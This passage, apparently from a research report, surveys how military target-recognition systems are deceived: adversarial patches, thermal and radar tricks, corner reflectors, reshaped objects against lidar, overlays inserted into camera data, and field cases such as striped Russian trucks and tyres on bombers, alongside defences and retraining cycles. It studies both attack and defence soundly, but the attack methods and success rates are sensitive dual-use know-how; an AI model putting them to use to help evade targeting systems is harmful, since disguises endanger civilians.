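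Long and colleagues report success rates of 71.5% in visible light and 75.6% in infrared, compared with 3% to 11% for single-colour boards. They present these as real-world results, but 71.5% is also their digital result for one detector, so it is unclear how much outdoor footage the figures represent. In a digital test without the heat prediction, infrared success fell from 73.8% to 20.7%, which suggests that a pattern computed for colour alone works poorly in infrared.

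Huang and colleagues designed patches that do not rely on the sun, using a search to choose from about 20 materials with known colours and emissivities and arrange them in rings and sectors, like a dartboard. They built none of the patches, but in simulations on drone images of vehicles, the patches succeeded 64% to 82% of the time, depending on the detector. The average was about 56% across simulated scenes such as snowfields, deserts and cities at night. Success meant that the detector either missed the vehicle or mislabelled it, and the published rates do not separate the two. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) also criticises existing patches for both bands as highly conspicuous to the eye.

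Most physical tests against thermal cameras have used people. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that adversarial patterns have to be coarse because heat spreads and blurs the edges, and because thermal cameras have low resolution and record brightness without colour. Their curved cold patches hid people in 92.59% of physical trials.

In *AdvDyn* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, made patterns of 48 squares from aluminium foil and insulating tape. In tests mostly at 2 to 8 m, a general pattern hid people 94% of the time indoors, 82% in fields and 53% in town. Patterns computed for each setting raised the rate to 91% in fields and 80% in town, but the field pattern worked only 31% of the time in town.

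They therefore built a panel of 24 elements whose emissivity changes with a small voltage, so the wearer could switch patterns. With the right pattern, the panel hid people 82% of the time in fields and 56% in town. These rates were 14 to 15 percentage points higher than with the wrong pattern, but lower than with the foil. In digital tests, the method succeeded 81% of the time against YOLOv5 but only 24% against YOLOv8.

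There is less evidence for vehicles. In a physical test in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), a small patch hid a vehicle from a detector for aerial thermal images. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) used real cars because earlier infrared experiments had used pedestrians or model cars. Long distances remain a problem. Through the same lens, the height of a person 8 m away appears more than 25 times the length of an eight-metre truck 1,000 m away.

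### An overlay inside the camera's data

Van Lier and colleagues, at TNO in the Netherlands, tested detectors on vehicles 1,000 to 4,500 m away, but they altered the video rather than the vehicles. They used recordings of seven Soviet-designed military vehicles, a pickup and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle in front of a visible-light camera by day and a thermal camera by day and night. The researchers trained YOLOv3 detectors on the recordings and computed a faint overlay for the whole picture, which changed the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%.

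The researchers report in their summary that one overlay cut average precision by a median of more than 95%, both at distances and on vehicles that they had not used to compute the overlay. Their detailed results support this figure only for the vehicles they had not used, and only when the thermal camera filmed them in daylight.

| Test | Average precision without overlay | With overlay | Mean reduction | Median reduction |
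|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, day, new vehicles | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% | 97% |
| Thermal, day, new distances | 0.55 | 0.07 | 89% | 90% |
| Thermal, night, new vehicles | 0.63 | 0.08 | 87% | 89% |
| Visible light, day, new vehicles | 0.70 | 0.19 | 75% | 78% |

Random noise of the same strength lowered average precision by less than 1%, so the computed pattern was responsible for the effect.

An overlay computed for one camera and time of day was much less effective on another. The overlay for daytime thermal images reduced average precision by 39% on nighttime thermal images and 29% on visible-light images. The one for nighttime thermal images reduced it by 42% on daytime thermal images and 18% on visible-light images. The visible-light overlay reduced thermal detection by only 7% by day and 2% at night. Each set of images had its own detector, so these tests changed the model as well as the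 images.

Software adds the overlay to each frame after the camera has recorded the scene, so nothing is painted on the vehicle. The overlay stays fixed in the frame while the vehicle moves. An attacker needs full knowledge of the detector to compute it and access to the camera or its data stream to insert it, for example during a software update or maintenance. Van Lier and colleagues consider such an attack generally unlikely because military systems have several layers of security.

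The overlay hides vehicles of every kind rather than making a tank look civilian. On daytime thermal images, the software's average precision for pickups fell by 97%. An operator might become suspicious if the software suddenly stopped reporting ordinary traffic.

### Imaging radar

Synthetic aperture radar, the kind used in Shaya's tests, combines echoes from successive points along its flight into a detailed picture. Its waves are typically centimetres long, so a thin coat of ordinary paint hardly affects them. The echo depends mainly on the vehicle's metal surfaces and the angles between them.

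A deceiver can alter a radar image with corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. Radar waves bounce off the plates and return towards the radar. For triangular plates with edges of length *a* and a radar of wavelength λ, the largest radar cross-section is 4π*a*⁴/(3λ²). With 30 cm edges and a 3 cm wavelength, this is about 38 m², the same as a metal ball nearly 7 m across. The lenses in Russian decoy drones also strengthen radar echoes.

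Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated four reflectors on and around military vehicles. Each reflector is visible from about a quarter of all compass directions, so they aimed the four 90 degrees apart to cover every side. A search then adjusted the exact positions and angles. The classifier gave a wrong label in 69.1% of cases, compared with 7.4% when the reflectors covered every side but had random positions, so bright spots alone had little effect. The success rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight.

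Any wrong label counted as a success, even if the classifier mistook a self-propelled gun for a tank, so these rates do not measure how often a vehicle would pass as civilian. The simulation also left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. On a real vehicle, the best positions for the reflectors might block moving parts or optical sensors. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on an imaging radar. They see one advantage over visible patterns, since people find radar images hard to interpret and the change need not be subtle.

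### Laser ranging

A laser scanner, or lidar, measures how long a pulse of light takes to return from a surface. Many such measurements produce a cloud of points that traces the object's shape. Stickers and paint barely move these points, so the deceiver has to change the object's shape or fire false laser pulses at the scanner. *OBJVanish* (2025) points out that firing false pulses requires specialised equipment.

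Changing an object's shape can fool a camera and a lidar at the same time. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues used a computer to shift points on the surfaces of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until driving software failed to detect them with either sensor. A real lidar on a vehicle missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up, the object escaped both sensors 85% to 90% of the time.

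The attackers had full knowledge of the software, but their objects also succeeded about 75% of the time against other systems that combine the two sensors. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025), attacks carried over from simulation to the real world, which supports testing such objects in simulation first.

A truck is much harder to reshape than a traffic cone. But a launcher built under the bodywork of a real delivery truck already has a civilian shape, so its crew does not have to compute one.

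### The odds with three sensors

Suppose a colour camera, a thermal camera and a radar each independently label a disguised missile truck civilian 30% of the time, and each mistake a real civilian truck for a military one 10% of the time. How often the combined system is wrong depends on how many of the three sensors must label a truck civilian before the system treats it as civilian.

| Civilian labels needed | Calculation for the disguised truck | Disguised truck passes as civilian | Real civilian truck treated as military |
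|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 − 0.7³ | 65.7% | 0.1% |
| Two, a majority | 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.3³ | 2.7% | 27.1% |

A majority vote improves on a single sensor in both respects. The other two rules improve one error at the expense of the other.

Galliott and Scholz propose a weapon that aborts whenever it detects a protected object, which follows the first rule. Each extra sensor that can trigger an abort makes the weapon safer for civilians but easier to deceive. The disguised truck passes as civilian 30% of the time with one sensor, 51% with two and 65.7% with three. The deceiver can also concentrate on the weakest sensor. If he fools one sensor 60% of the time and the other two only 10% each, at least one sensor labels the truck civilian in 67.6% of cases.

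Requiring all three sensors to agree would stop most of this deception, but it would also remove protection from more than a quarter of real civilian trucks. The requirement makes even less sense for a red cross. A colour camera can read the emblem, but radar cannot detect ordinary paint and a thermal camera may miss it at night. A system that needed all three to detect the cross would fail to recognise genuine ambulances as protected.

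These rates are invented, and none of the experiments above measured how often three sensors label a military vehicle civilian. Most tested ways to hide the target. A sensor that misses the truck gives no label, so designers also need a rule for cases where one sensor reports a military truck and another reports nothing.

### Why sensors fail together

The 2.7% figure holds only if the sensors make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in 20% of cases a single cause, such as a convincing lorry body, fools all three at once. In the other cases, each sensor errs independently 12.5% of the time, so its total error rate is still 30%.

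| Civilian labels needed | Independent errors | Shared cause in 20% of cases | Sensors always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65.7% | 46.4% | 30% |
| Two | 21.6% | 23.4% | 30% |
| All three | 2.7% | 20.2% | 30% |

When the errors share a cause, the disguised truck gets three civilian labels more than seven times as often as when they are independent. Requiring the labels to agree then takes some protection away from real civilians without stopping much deception.

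A single cause often makes several sensors err together. The objects that Cao and colleagues reshaped altered both the camera image and the point cloud, and the coloured boards that Long and colleagues used altered both the visible and thermal images. Distance and bad weather can also weaken several sensors at once. In other cases, fooling one sensor makes another harder to fool. Aluminium foil can make a warm surface look cool to a thermal camera, but it may glint in sunlight and return a strong radar echo. A deceiver who relied on foil might therefore get civilian labels from all three sensors less often than 2.7% of the time.

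Many systems combine data from several sensors before the software looks for objects. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, calls this early fusion and distinguishes it from late fusion, which merges the separate results of each sensor. In a combined model, training determines how much weight each sensor gets, and the weights can be very unequal.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine a camera with radar, two of which detect objects. Strong motion blur in the camera image reduced the average precision of both detectors by 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points reduced it by less than 3%. Such models commonly find candidate objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match them, so the radar can rarely recover an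 object that the camera missed. The blur was a general disturbance rather than a pattern computed to fool the model, but *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes a patch that attacked only the camera and still prevented a model that also used lidar from detecting a vehicle.

An attacker can also target the step that matches the sensors' data. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* describes a method meant to make an object appear in different positions in the visible and infrared images. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) instead created a decoy by adding a false object to the camera image and a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. A model that combined the two treated the false object as real in 85.5% of attempts across 400 street scenes. They simulated the false signals and did not build the projector and transmitter that a real attack would need.

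## How deception is detected and how long it lasts

Besides combining sensors, an army can counter a deception by changing its model, searching for the deception itself, or checking the model's output against other evidence. These all take time or data, so a new deception usually works for a while.

### Retraining the model

The simplest response is to retrain the detection model on correctly labelled photographs of the deception. Few armies have many such pictures. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used 24 training images for each of 15 types of military vehicle. Pictures of vehicles under foliage, nets or multispectral camouflage were available for only seven types. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) recommends synthetic images as a cheap supplement, but how much they help depends on their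 realism and variety.

In adversarial training, engineers compute a pattern that misleads the model at each training step, then adjust the model until it gives the right answer anyway. They don't need a captured example to do this. *IPG* (2025) points out that a patch can go in so many places that computing a new one at every step is impractical when training detectors. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation to about that of ordinary training. They combined small patches with faint noise over the whole picture, and tested the detector against attackers who had full knowledge of it.

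| Images of people | Average precision, ordinary training | Patches alone | Patches and noise (PBCAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 96.2% | Not given | 95.4% |
| Patch held in front of the body | 37.3% | 35.4% | 77.6% |
| Patterned clothing, first design | 0.2% | 1.6% | 60.2% |
| Patterned clothing, second design | 0.3% | 0.8% | 56.4% |

Training a detector on patches alone gave almost no protection against patterned clothing, so an army that has prepared only for patches may still miss a truck painted all over with a similar pattern.

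Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, found a less demanding method for detecting cars from above, using only 780 labelled training images. They pasted patches of random colours onto the cars and blacked out the backgrounds in part of the training. The original detector gave real cars with a printed adversarial patch on the roof an average score of 0.01. Ordinary retraining on pictures of the same street raised the score to 0.38, and the new method raised it to 0.75. In digital tests, the strongest patch computed with knowledge of the defence still lowered the score to 0.48, just under the usual threshold of 0.5.

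### Van Etten's search for patches

A patch that hides a truck may itself be easy to find. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Adam Van Etten of IQT Labs, an American research group, describes pasting ten patches published by Thys, Adhikari and their colleagues into satellite images and training a detector to look for them. The detector achieved an F1 score of 0.999 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

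Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, then tried to make patches that were harder to find. He trained a detector on drone photographs of buses, cars, trucks and vans, taken from many heights and angles, and generated 24 patches to fool it. The patches varied in size, colour and opacity, and the fainter ones let some of the vehicle show through. Most were meant to hide the vehicle, but some were meant to make the detector mislabel it, for instance by identifying a car as a truck.

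He trained a second detector to find patches, using ten of the 24, and tested it on all of them.

| Patch | F1 for vehicles | F1 for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | – |
| Average of all 24 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Aimed at the label only, faint | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Aimed at the label only, nearly opaque | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| First black-and-white patch | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Second black-and-white patch | 0.38 | 0.12 |

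Van Etten concludes that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide. This compares the patches' score of 0.68 with 0.55 for vehicles without patches. The patches were 79% more detectable than the vehicles that carried them, which scored 0.38.

Larger and more opaque patches lowered vehicle detection more, with correlations of 0.83 for size and 0.76 for opacity, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But large, opaque patches also tended to be easier to find, so Van Etten recommends small, faint ones for real camouflage.

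The two black-and-white patches were the exception. The first was fully opaque and reduced vehicle detection more than any other patch, yet the patch detector hardly ever found it. Van Etten suspects that it looked too different from the ten training patches. The other 12 unseen patches averaged 0.73, almost the same as the 0.75 for the training patches, but several had nearly the same settings as a training patch. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that a detector can find known kinds of patch than that it can find new ones. Van Etten also added every patch digitally, and a half-transparent patch would be hard to reproduce in paint.

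### Patches made to escape the search

Later work confirms that unfamiliar patches are the main difficulty. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained patch detectors on one patch at a time. The best reached about 99% accuracy on the patch it had learned, but the best average accuracy on nine other patches was 77% to 80%. They warn that high accuracy on known patches can give "a false sense of security".

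*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94 patches. Some defences find the patch and blank it out, while others repaint suspicious areas. Average precision for people was 31% without a defence and about 76% with the best ones. One of these took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a drone flying at 50 metres per second to travel 1.5 km. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove the people from the image.

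Most defences did little against patches that resembled natural pictures, but those patches were also weak. Without a defence, average precision stayed above 70% against them, while three less natural kinds of patch reduced it to between 34% and 44%. A deceiver may therefore gain little by making a patch look natural to evade defences.

Many defences failed to stop patches computed with knowledge of the particular defence. Retraining three defences on a new collection of patches raised average precision by 15 points, but the gains on unfamiliar patterns varied widely. Against one such pattern, one retrained defence improved from 4% to 71%, while another improved only from 18% to 22%.

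Defences that search for patches also rely on the pattern having an edge. Li and colleagues tested ten defences that search for patches or filter out their effects, and none achieved an average precision above 6% against patterned clothing. A truck painted all over with an adversarial pattern would probably cause the same problem.

### Rejecting unfamiliar objects

A system can reject objects that look unlike its training data without identifying the deception. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, one such method rejected many adversarial images as well as unknown objects. But the range of possible unknown objects is enormous, and a strict rule also rejects familiar objects that are dirty, damaged or badly lit.

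Some models keep adjusting to new data while in use. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested four methods for this. The methods struggled to recognise known classes and reject unknown ones at the same time, and they used some unknown objects to update the models. A military model that updated itself this way might learn from the enemy's deception.

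Software that rejects an image as suspicious also has not identified the object in it. If a weapon must hold fire whenever its software cannot classify a target confidently, a strange pattern protects a truck even when the software has detected the pattern. Rejection works as a defence against the pattern only if someone else then examines the truck.

### Other angles, earlier images and human reviewers

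A second look from a different position can expose a patch that worked the first time. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that fixed patches become less effective when the camera moves relative to them. In Zheng's physical tests, detection was 30 to 50 points worse when the camera was within 30 degrees of directly in front of the patch than at other angles, even with defences in place. A drone can therefore circle a suspicious object, if it has the fuel and no one shoots it down, but circling won't expose a truck with a real lorry body, which looks like a lorry from every side. To counter camera movement, some researchers have displayed patches on portable screens or switched between several patches as the camera moves.

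Comparing a new image with an earlier one of the same place can reveal that something has arrived, whatever it looks like. An enemy with a pre-war photograph of Boeing's plant in Seattle could have seen that the fake suburb on its roof was new. The method needs an earlier image taken from a similar angle. It is of little use on a busy road, where every passing lorry shows up as a change, and it doesn't show whether a new tank is real or a decoy.

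People notice things that software has not been trained to detect, such as a garish square on a truck's roof. But they get tired, and they may see only what the software forwards. Reifschneider cites a simulated security-camera exercise in which two-thirds of operators missed an obvious event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices.

### Telling decoys from real equipment

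Human reviewers may recognise a decoy by its surroundings. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* describes a Russian dummy that stood alone in the open, where real crews would rarely leave a tank. Poor images make this harder. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, many Ukrainian decoys look real enough from a drone at altitude, and Russian analysts work from low-resolution video. It cites as evidence Russia's claims to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. As with the HIMARS claims, exaggeration is another possible explanation.

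Radar may expose a dummy that looks right on camera. The Danish armed forces tested decoys against satellite radar in June 2026. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* explains that an object that looks like a tank to the eye can look entirely different on radar. ICEYE has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells radar images, but the claim is consistent with the coarse radar detail of Inflatech's decoys.

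Software can also learn a decoy's faults from examples. In *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*, Saab, which makes camouflage, expects poor decoys to become less useful as a result, and decoys designed around the features that software relies on to become more valuable. An army that captures a decoy can train its model on that decoy's seams, but the next batch may have different ones.

### The retraining cycle

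How long a new pattern works depends mainly on how long the enemy takes to gather enough images, retrain the model and install it in the weapons that search for the target. After that, the deceiver needs another pattern.

The first is collecting images. A system that saves only detections won't save images of a truck the detector misses, so someone has to notice the truck in raw footage. Estimates of how many images are enough vary widely. The military study above used 24 per vehicle type and Wang and colleagues used 780 in all, while an engineer quoted in the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) thinks striped paint would require thousands. If drones record 40 usable images a day, collecting 780 takes about three weeks and collecting 2,000 takes 50 days. Painting only a few trucks slows collection but also protects fewer trucks.

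People then have to label the pictures. Wang and colleagues point out that aerial footage is abundant but labels are scarce, because each site has its own camera height, angle and light. Labellers of military pictures must also recognise the vehicle under its disguise and have permission to see the images.

Testing comes next, because retraining can make a model worse at tasks it used to handle well. Wang's method scored well against patches, but when motion blurred the pictures, the average score for cars without patches was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary retraining. An army that skipped this test might deploy a model that resists patches but has trouble with fast-moving vehicles.

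Finally, the new model has to reach the weapons. The US Navy has shortened this part of the cycle for underwater drones that hunt mines. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that update time fell from six months to a few days, as the Navy demonstrated in an exercise in autumn 2023. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* gives separate figures for retraining, which fell from twelve months to six days, and installation, which fell from six months to six days. Domino supplies the software, so it has an interest in these numbers.

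A drone that returns to its crew is easy to update, but a missile in storage may keep an old detection model for much longer, so a pattern that fails against the drone could still work against the missile. Each round of deception also adds patterns to the enemy's training set. The deceiver then has to find a new pattern that differs more from the earlier ones, as Van Etten's black-and-white patches did.

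### Why an ordinary disguise lasts longer

Retraining a detection model works well against a striking pattern because civilians don't use it. If every truck with certain stripes is military, the model can learn to treat the stripes as proof that a truck is military, and few civilians will be mistaken for targets as a result.

An ordinary disguise gives the model no such clue. Suppose five of every 1,000 white delivery lorries in a region carry missile launchers, and all 1,000 look the same from above. A well-trained model should give each lorry a "military" score of 0.005, however many pictures it learns from. The system then reports all 1,000 lorries if its threshold is below 0.005, and none if it is higher. Retraining helps only if the disguise has a visible fault, such as the wrong number of wheels, which the deceiver can correct once he learns of it.

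The searching army then has to rely on behaviour. Reifschneider tested this approach on attack boats disguised as pleasure boats, using a week of recorded ship movements from the US coast with simulated attacks added. His software compared the camera's label with the boat's speed towards the port, and raised an alarm if a boat labelled as a pleasure boat approached at more than 10.9 knots. This caught 94% to 95% of boats that turned straight towards the port within four nautical miles and attacked at 15 to 20 knots. A check on speed alone, with a limit of 21.9 knots, caught about 12%.

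Disguising a military vessel as a civilian one may fool a single sensor, but the deception is harder to sustain when operators compare several sources. Radar tracks, visual identification, radio contact and registration records can reveal inconsistencies between a vessel's appearance and its behavior. How long the disguise lasts depends partly on how often operators check these sources and how quickly they share the results.

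Even this defence flags genuine civilians. The two checks together flagged 4.9% of all harmless approaches, but 12.3% of those by real pleasure boats, the type the attacker imitates. On land, the comparison can fail completely. It would have failed with the lorries that carried Ukraine's drones in June 2025, because they both looked and moved like ordinary delivery lorries.

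## Deception against systems in use

In the experiments on patches and camouflage, researchers chose the detector, the distance and often the light. A truck driver near the front knows none of these things about the drone overhead, and outsiders know little about how such drones perform. A photograph can show that an army has tried a deception but not whether it worked, and a test can show that a model failed against one. Strike records could show that a weapon passed over real targets because of a deception, but armies rarely publish them.

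### Striped trucks in occupied Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks covered in black and white stripes began to circulate. UNITED24 Media cites a 30 May Defense Express report about a KamAZ truck. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, roughly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

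Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. One of its weapons was the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone with a reported price of $6,000. The operator selects an object, which software may already have flagged, and the drone dives at it without further steering. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) describes the stripes as a countermeasure to the Hornet's optics and adds that nobody has yet reported how well they work. This explanation for the stripes comes from Russian bloggers, journalists and outside experts, not the Russian army, but it fits the timing of the Ukrainian attacks.

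### How paint can work without a calculation

The people who painted stripes on the trucks probably had no copy of the Hornet drone's software. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that they may not need one, because the paint makes the trucks look unlike the images the software was trained on. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, also expects some effect if the training data doesn't include the stripes. The cues in that data probably include dark green paint and the letter Z that marks many of the invasion force's vehicles.

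The four-strip classifier used earlier to explain adversarial patches shows how much the success of such paint depends on chance. Its weights are +3, −4, +2 and −1, and a total above zero means "military truck".

| Roof | Brightness of the strips | Total | "Military truck" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Narrow stripes, white first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 0.99 |
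| Narrow stripes, black first | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −5 | 0.01 |
| Broad stripes, white first | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Broad stripes, black first | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Two of the four striped roofs are labelled civilian, and the other two score as more military than before. A computed pattern got the civilian label by changing each strip by only 0.1. Stripes chosen without access to the model's weights change the score a lot, but the painter cannot predict in which direction.

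The stripes may be more likely to work against a real detector, because the Russians don't need it to assign any particular label. If the drone searches only for listed military vehicles, a striped truck escapes whether the model classifies it as a bus or a shed, or doesn't detect it at all. The stripes fail only if the model can still recognize the truck from its wheels, cab and outline.

De Cubber suggests that military models may be especially vulnerable to unfamiliar paint because developers have to tightly limit what the models count as targets. Developers who train a model on military buses, for example, would not want it to label school buses as military too. These limits protect civilians, but they also make a model more likely to miss a military truck that no longer resembles the training pictures.

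Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to stop working once the model has been retrained on it. The swirls on the trucks may already have been a second scheme. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, warns that a model retrained too aggressively might flag a civilian vehicle whose logo resembles the stripes. Her comments appear in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which reprints a France 24 report.

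### Heat cameras and human operators

Marijan doubts that the stripes help much against a drone that relies on a thermal camera, since they don't change the heat of the engine. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says the result depends on how the drone combines its two kinds of camera and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. Sunshine might make the stripes show up in infrared by day, but at night only the truck's own heat would remain.

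Stripes are less likely to fool human operators, because a person can easily recognise a striped truck. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and strike targets by itself, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab, likewise says that remote operators still fly the drones.

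The stripes could still help while the software is searching, if one operator supervises several drones and looks only at what the software flags. Newdick thinks the Russians probably intend the stripes to disrupt this search. Once an operator has selected the truck, the drone only has to keep following the same part of the picture, and bold stripes might make that easier.

Newdick also points out that the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like the truck, so anyone who sees it can assume it is hostile.

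Several Russian bloggers were sceptical too. According to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), the channel Two Majors wrote that the paint would help only a KamAZ in a herd of zebras. It cited an experiment in which the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok recognised both the truck and the camouflage. But these are large, general models that were asked about a picture, whereas a drone's detector is usually much smaller and has to find the truck in a moving scene. If the bloggers used one of the photographs in circulation, the truck also filled far more of the image than it would from the air.

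### The missing strike figures

No published strike data establish whether striped paint reduces truck losses. Charter 97 quotes the monitoring project Oko Gora, which counted more than 60 trucks burned on two southern highways in three weeks of May. Most or all of those weeks came before the first reports of striped trucks, and the count does not break down losses by paint.

In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the paint will not hinder his crews at all. He gives no figures, and he would have reason to say the same if the paint were working. The Russian bloggers' doubts are slightly more credible because they go against their own side's interest, but the bloggers have no strike data either.

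If drones destroyed 10% of the plain trucks on a road in a month and 5% of the striped ones, an analyst would have to follow about 435 trucks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual confidence level. The two groups would also have to use the same roads at the same times, since commanders might paint the trucks they send on the most dangerous routes.

Strike videos show only trucks that a drone found, so they cannot reveal how many striped trucks drove past unnoticed. Ukraine could learn more by searching its raw drone footage for striped trucks that the software had missed. Brave1's spokesman said that both sides keep adapting, but declined to discuss specifics.

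### A military truck in civilian colours

About a week after the first striped trucks appeared, the monitoring project Krymskyi Veter reported that a military Ural-4320 in occupied Crimea had been repainted in civilian colours and modified to resemble a commercial dump truck. Khomenko cites the report, dated 8 June, in *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones*. The driver wore civilian clothes, but the truck still had military number plates.

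Whoever spotted the truck could read its plates, but a drone at altitude probably could not. If a human chooses the Hornet's targets, this disguise is better against it than stripes, because it is meant to deceive the operator as well as the software. A heat camera is also less of a threat, since a real dump truck has a hot engine too.

Krymskyi Veter also reported that the Russian command in the area had ordered wider use of civilian vehicles to carry fuel. Separate footage from Exilenova+ showed passenger cars loaded with fuel cans, reportedly for military units. Labelling such vehicles as civilian would be correct, as it would have been for the lorries that carried Ukraine's drones in 2025. Khomenko does not say whether any of these vehicles escaped an attack because of their appearance. Civilians on the same roads are in more danger if drone operators stop trusting a vehicle's civilian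 appearance.

### Tyres on bombers

Around August 2023, Russia began laying old car tyres on the wings and fuselages of its bombers. A satellite photographed a Tu-95MS covered in them at Engels air base on 28 August. The news outlet The War Zone suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that steer by matching images.

An image-matching missile compares the view from its camera with a stored picture of the target, so it does not need a model that has learned what bombers look like. Suppose it divides the view into 100 squares and attacks if at least 85 match the stored picture. If the bomber fills 40 squares and the tyres on it change half of those, only 80 squares match and the missile does not attack.

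Countering the tyres is also simpler than retraining a classifier. The attacker could replace the stored picture with a new satellite photograph of the bomber with its tyres. The ground crew would then have to rearrange the tyres, and the attacker would need another photograph. The tyres would hardly affect a seeker that mainly matched the runways and buildings around the bomber.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of how to confuse computer vision. She said many models then have difficulty recognising the plane. Newdick treats her remark as confirmation of the theory. The remark is good evidence that American specialists knew of models that failed in this way, but she gave no error rates and described no missile that had missed. She was also talking about recognition models,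 which work differently from an image-matching seeker.

Russia has tried other visual deceptions against the same kinds of weapon. RFE/RL reports that Russia painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, and Newdick reports that it shaded its warships in Crimea to break up their silhouettes.

### What dazzle paint was for

The stripes on the trucks resemble dazzle paint, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to protect ships from German submarines. Torpedoes then ran straight, so a submarine's captain had to aim at where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University told France 24 that captains judged a ship's speed and heading from cues such as the height of its masts and the angle of its bow. Dazzle paint made those cues harder to read.

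A small error in judging a ship's speed could make a torpedo miss. A torpedo travelling at 18 metres per second takes about 56 seconds to cover 1,000 metres, and in that time a ship moving at 6 metres per second travels 333 metres. If the attacking captain misjudges the ship's speed by 20%, the torpedo arrives 67 metres from the point he aimed at. If he aimed at the middle of a 120-metre ship, it misses.

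A drone corrects its course all the way to the truck, so an early error about speed or heading matters much less. The truck's stripes therefore have to prevent recognition instead, and dazzle's record at sea is poor evidence of whether they work. That record is also uncertain. Charter 97 reports that submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships more often because they were easier to see, but it cites no figures.

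### Marines under a cardboard box

*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes the best-known test of simple tricks against military recognition software. Engineers working with the research agency DARPA spent six days training a system to detect people by having a group of Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, they placed the system in the middle of a traffic circle and asked eight Marines to reach it undetected.

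Two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped the branches from a fir tree and walked behind them. The system detected none of the eight, although a human guard would have noticed a moving box at once.

The Marines knew only that the system had learned from people walking, so they avoided looking like people walking, which required no computation. This supports the reasoning behind the striped trucks better than expert opinion does, because the Marines tried their tricks on a working system. But the story is an anecdote Scharre heard from a DARPA official, not a published experiment. There were also only eight attempts, and even if they had been independent, the result would be compatible with a system that detected such tricks up to about 31% of the time. The system was trained on only six days of footage of one group, so one with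 more varied data might have done better.

### Maven's accuracy without deception

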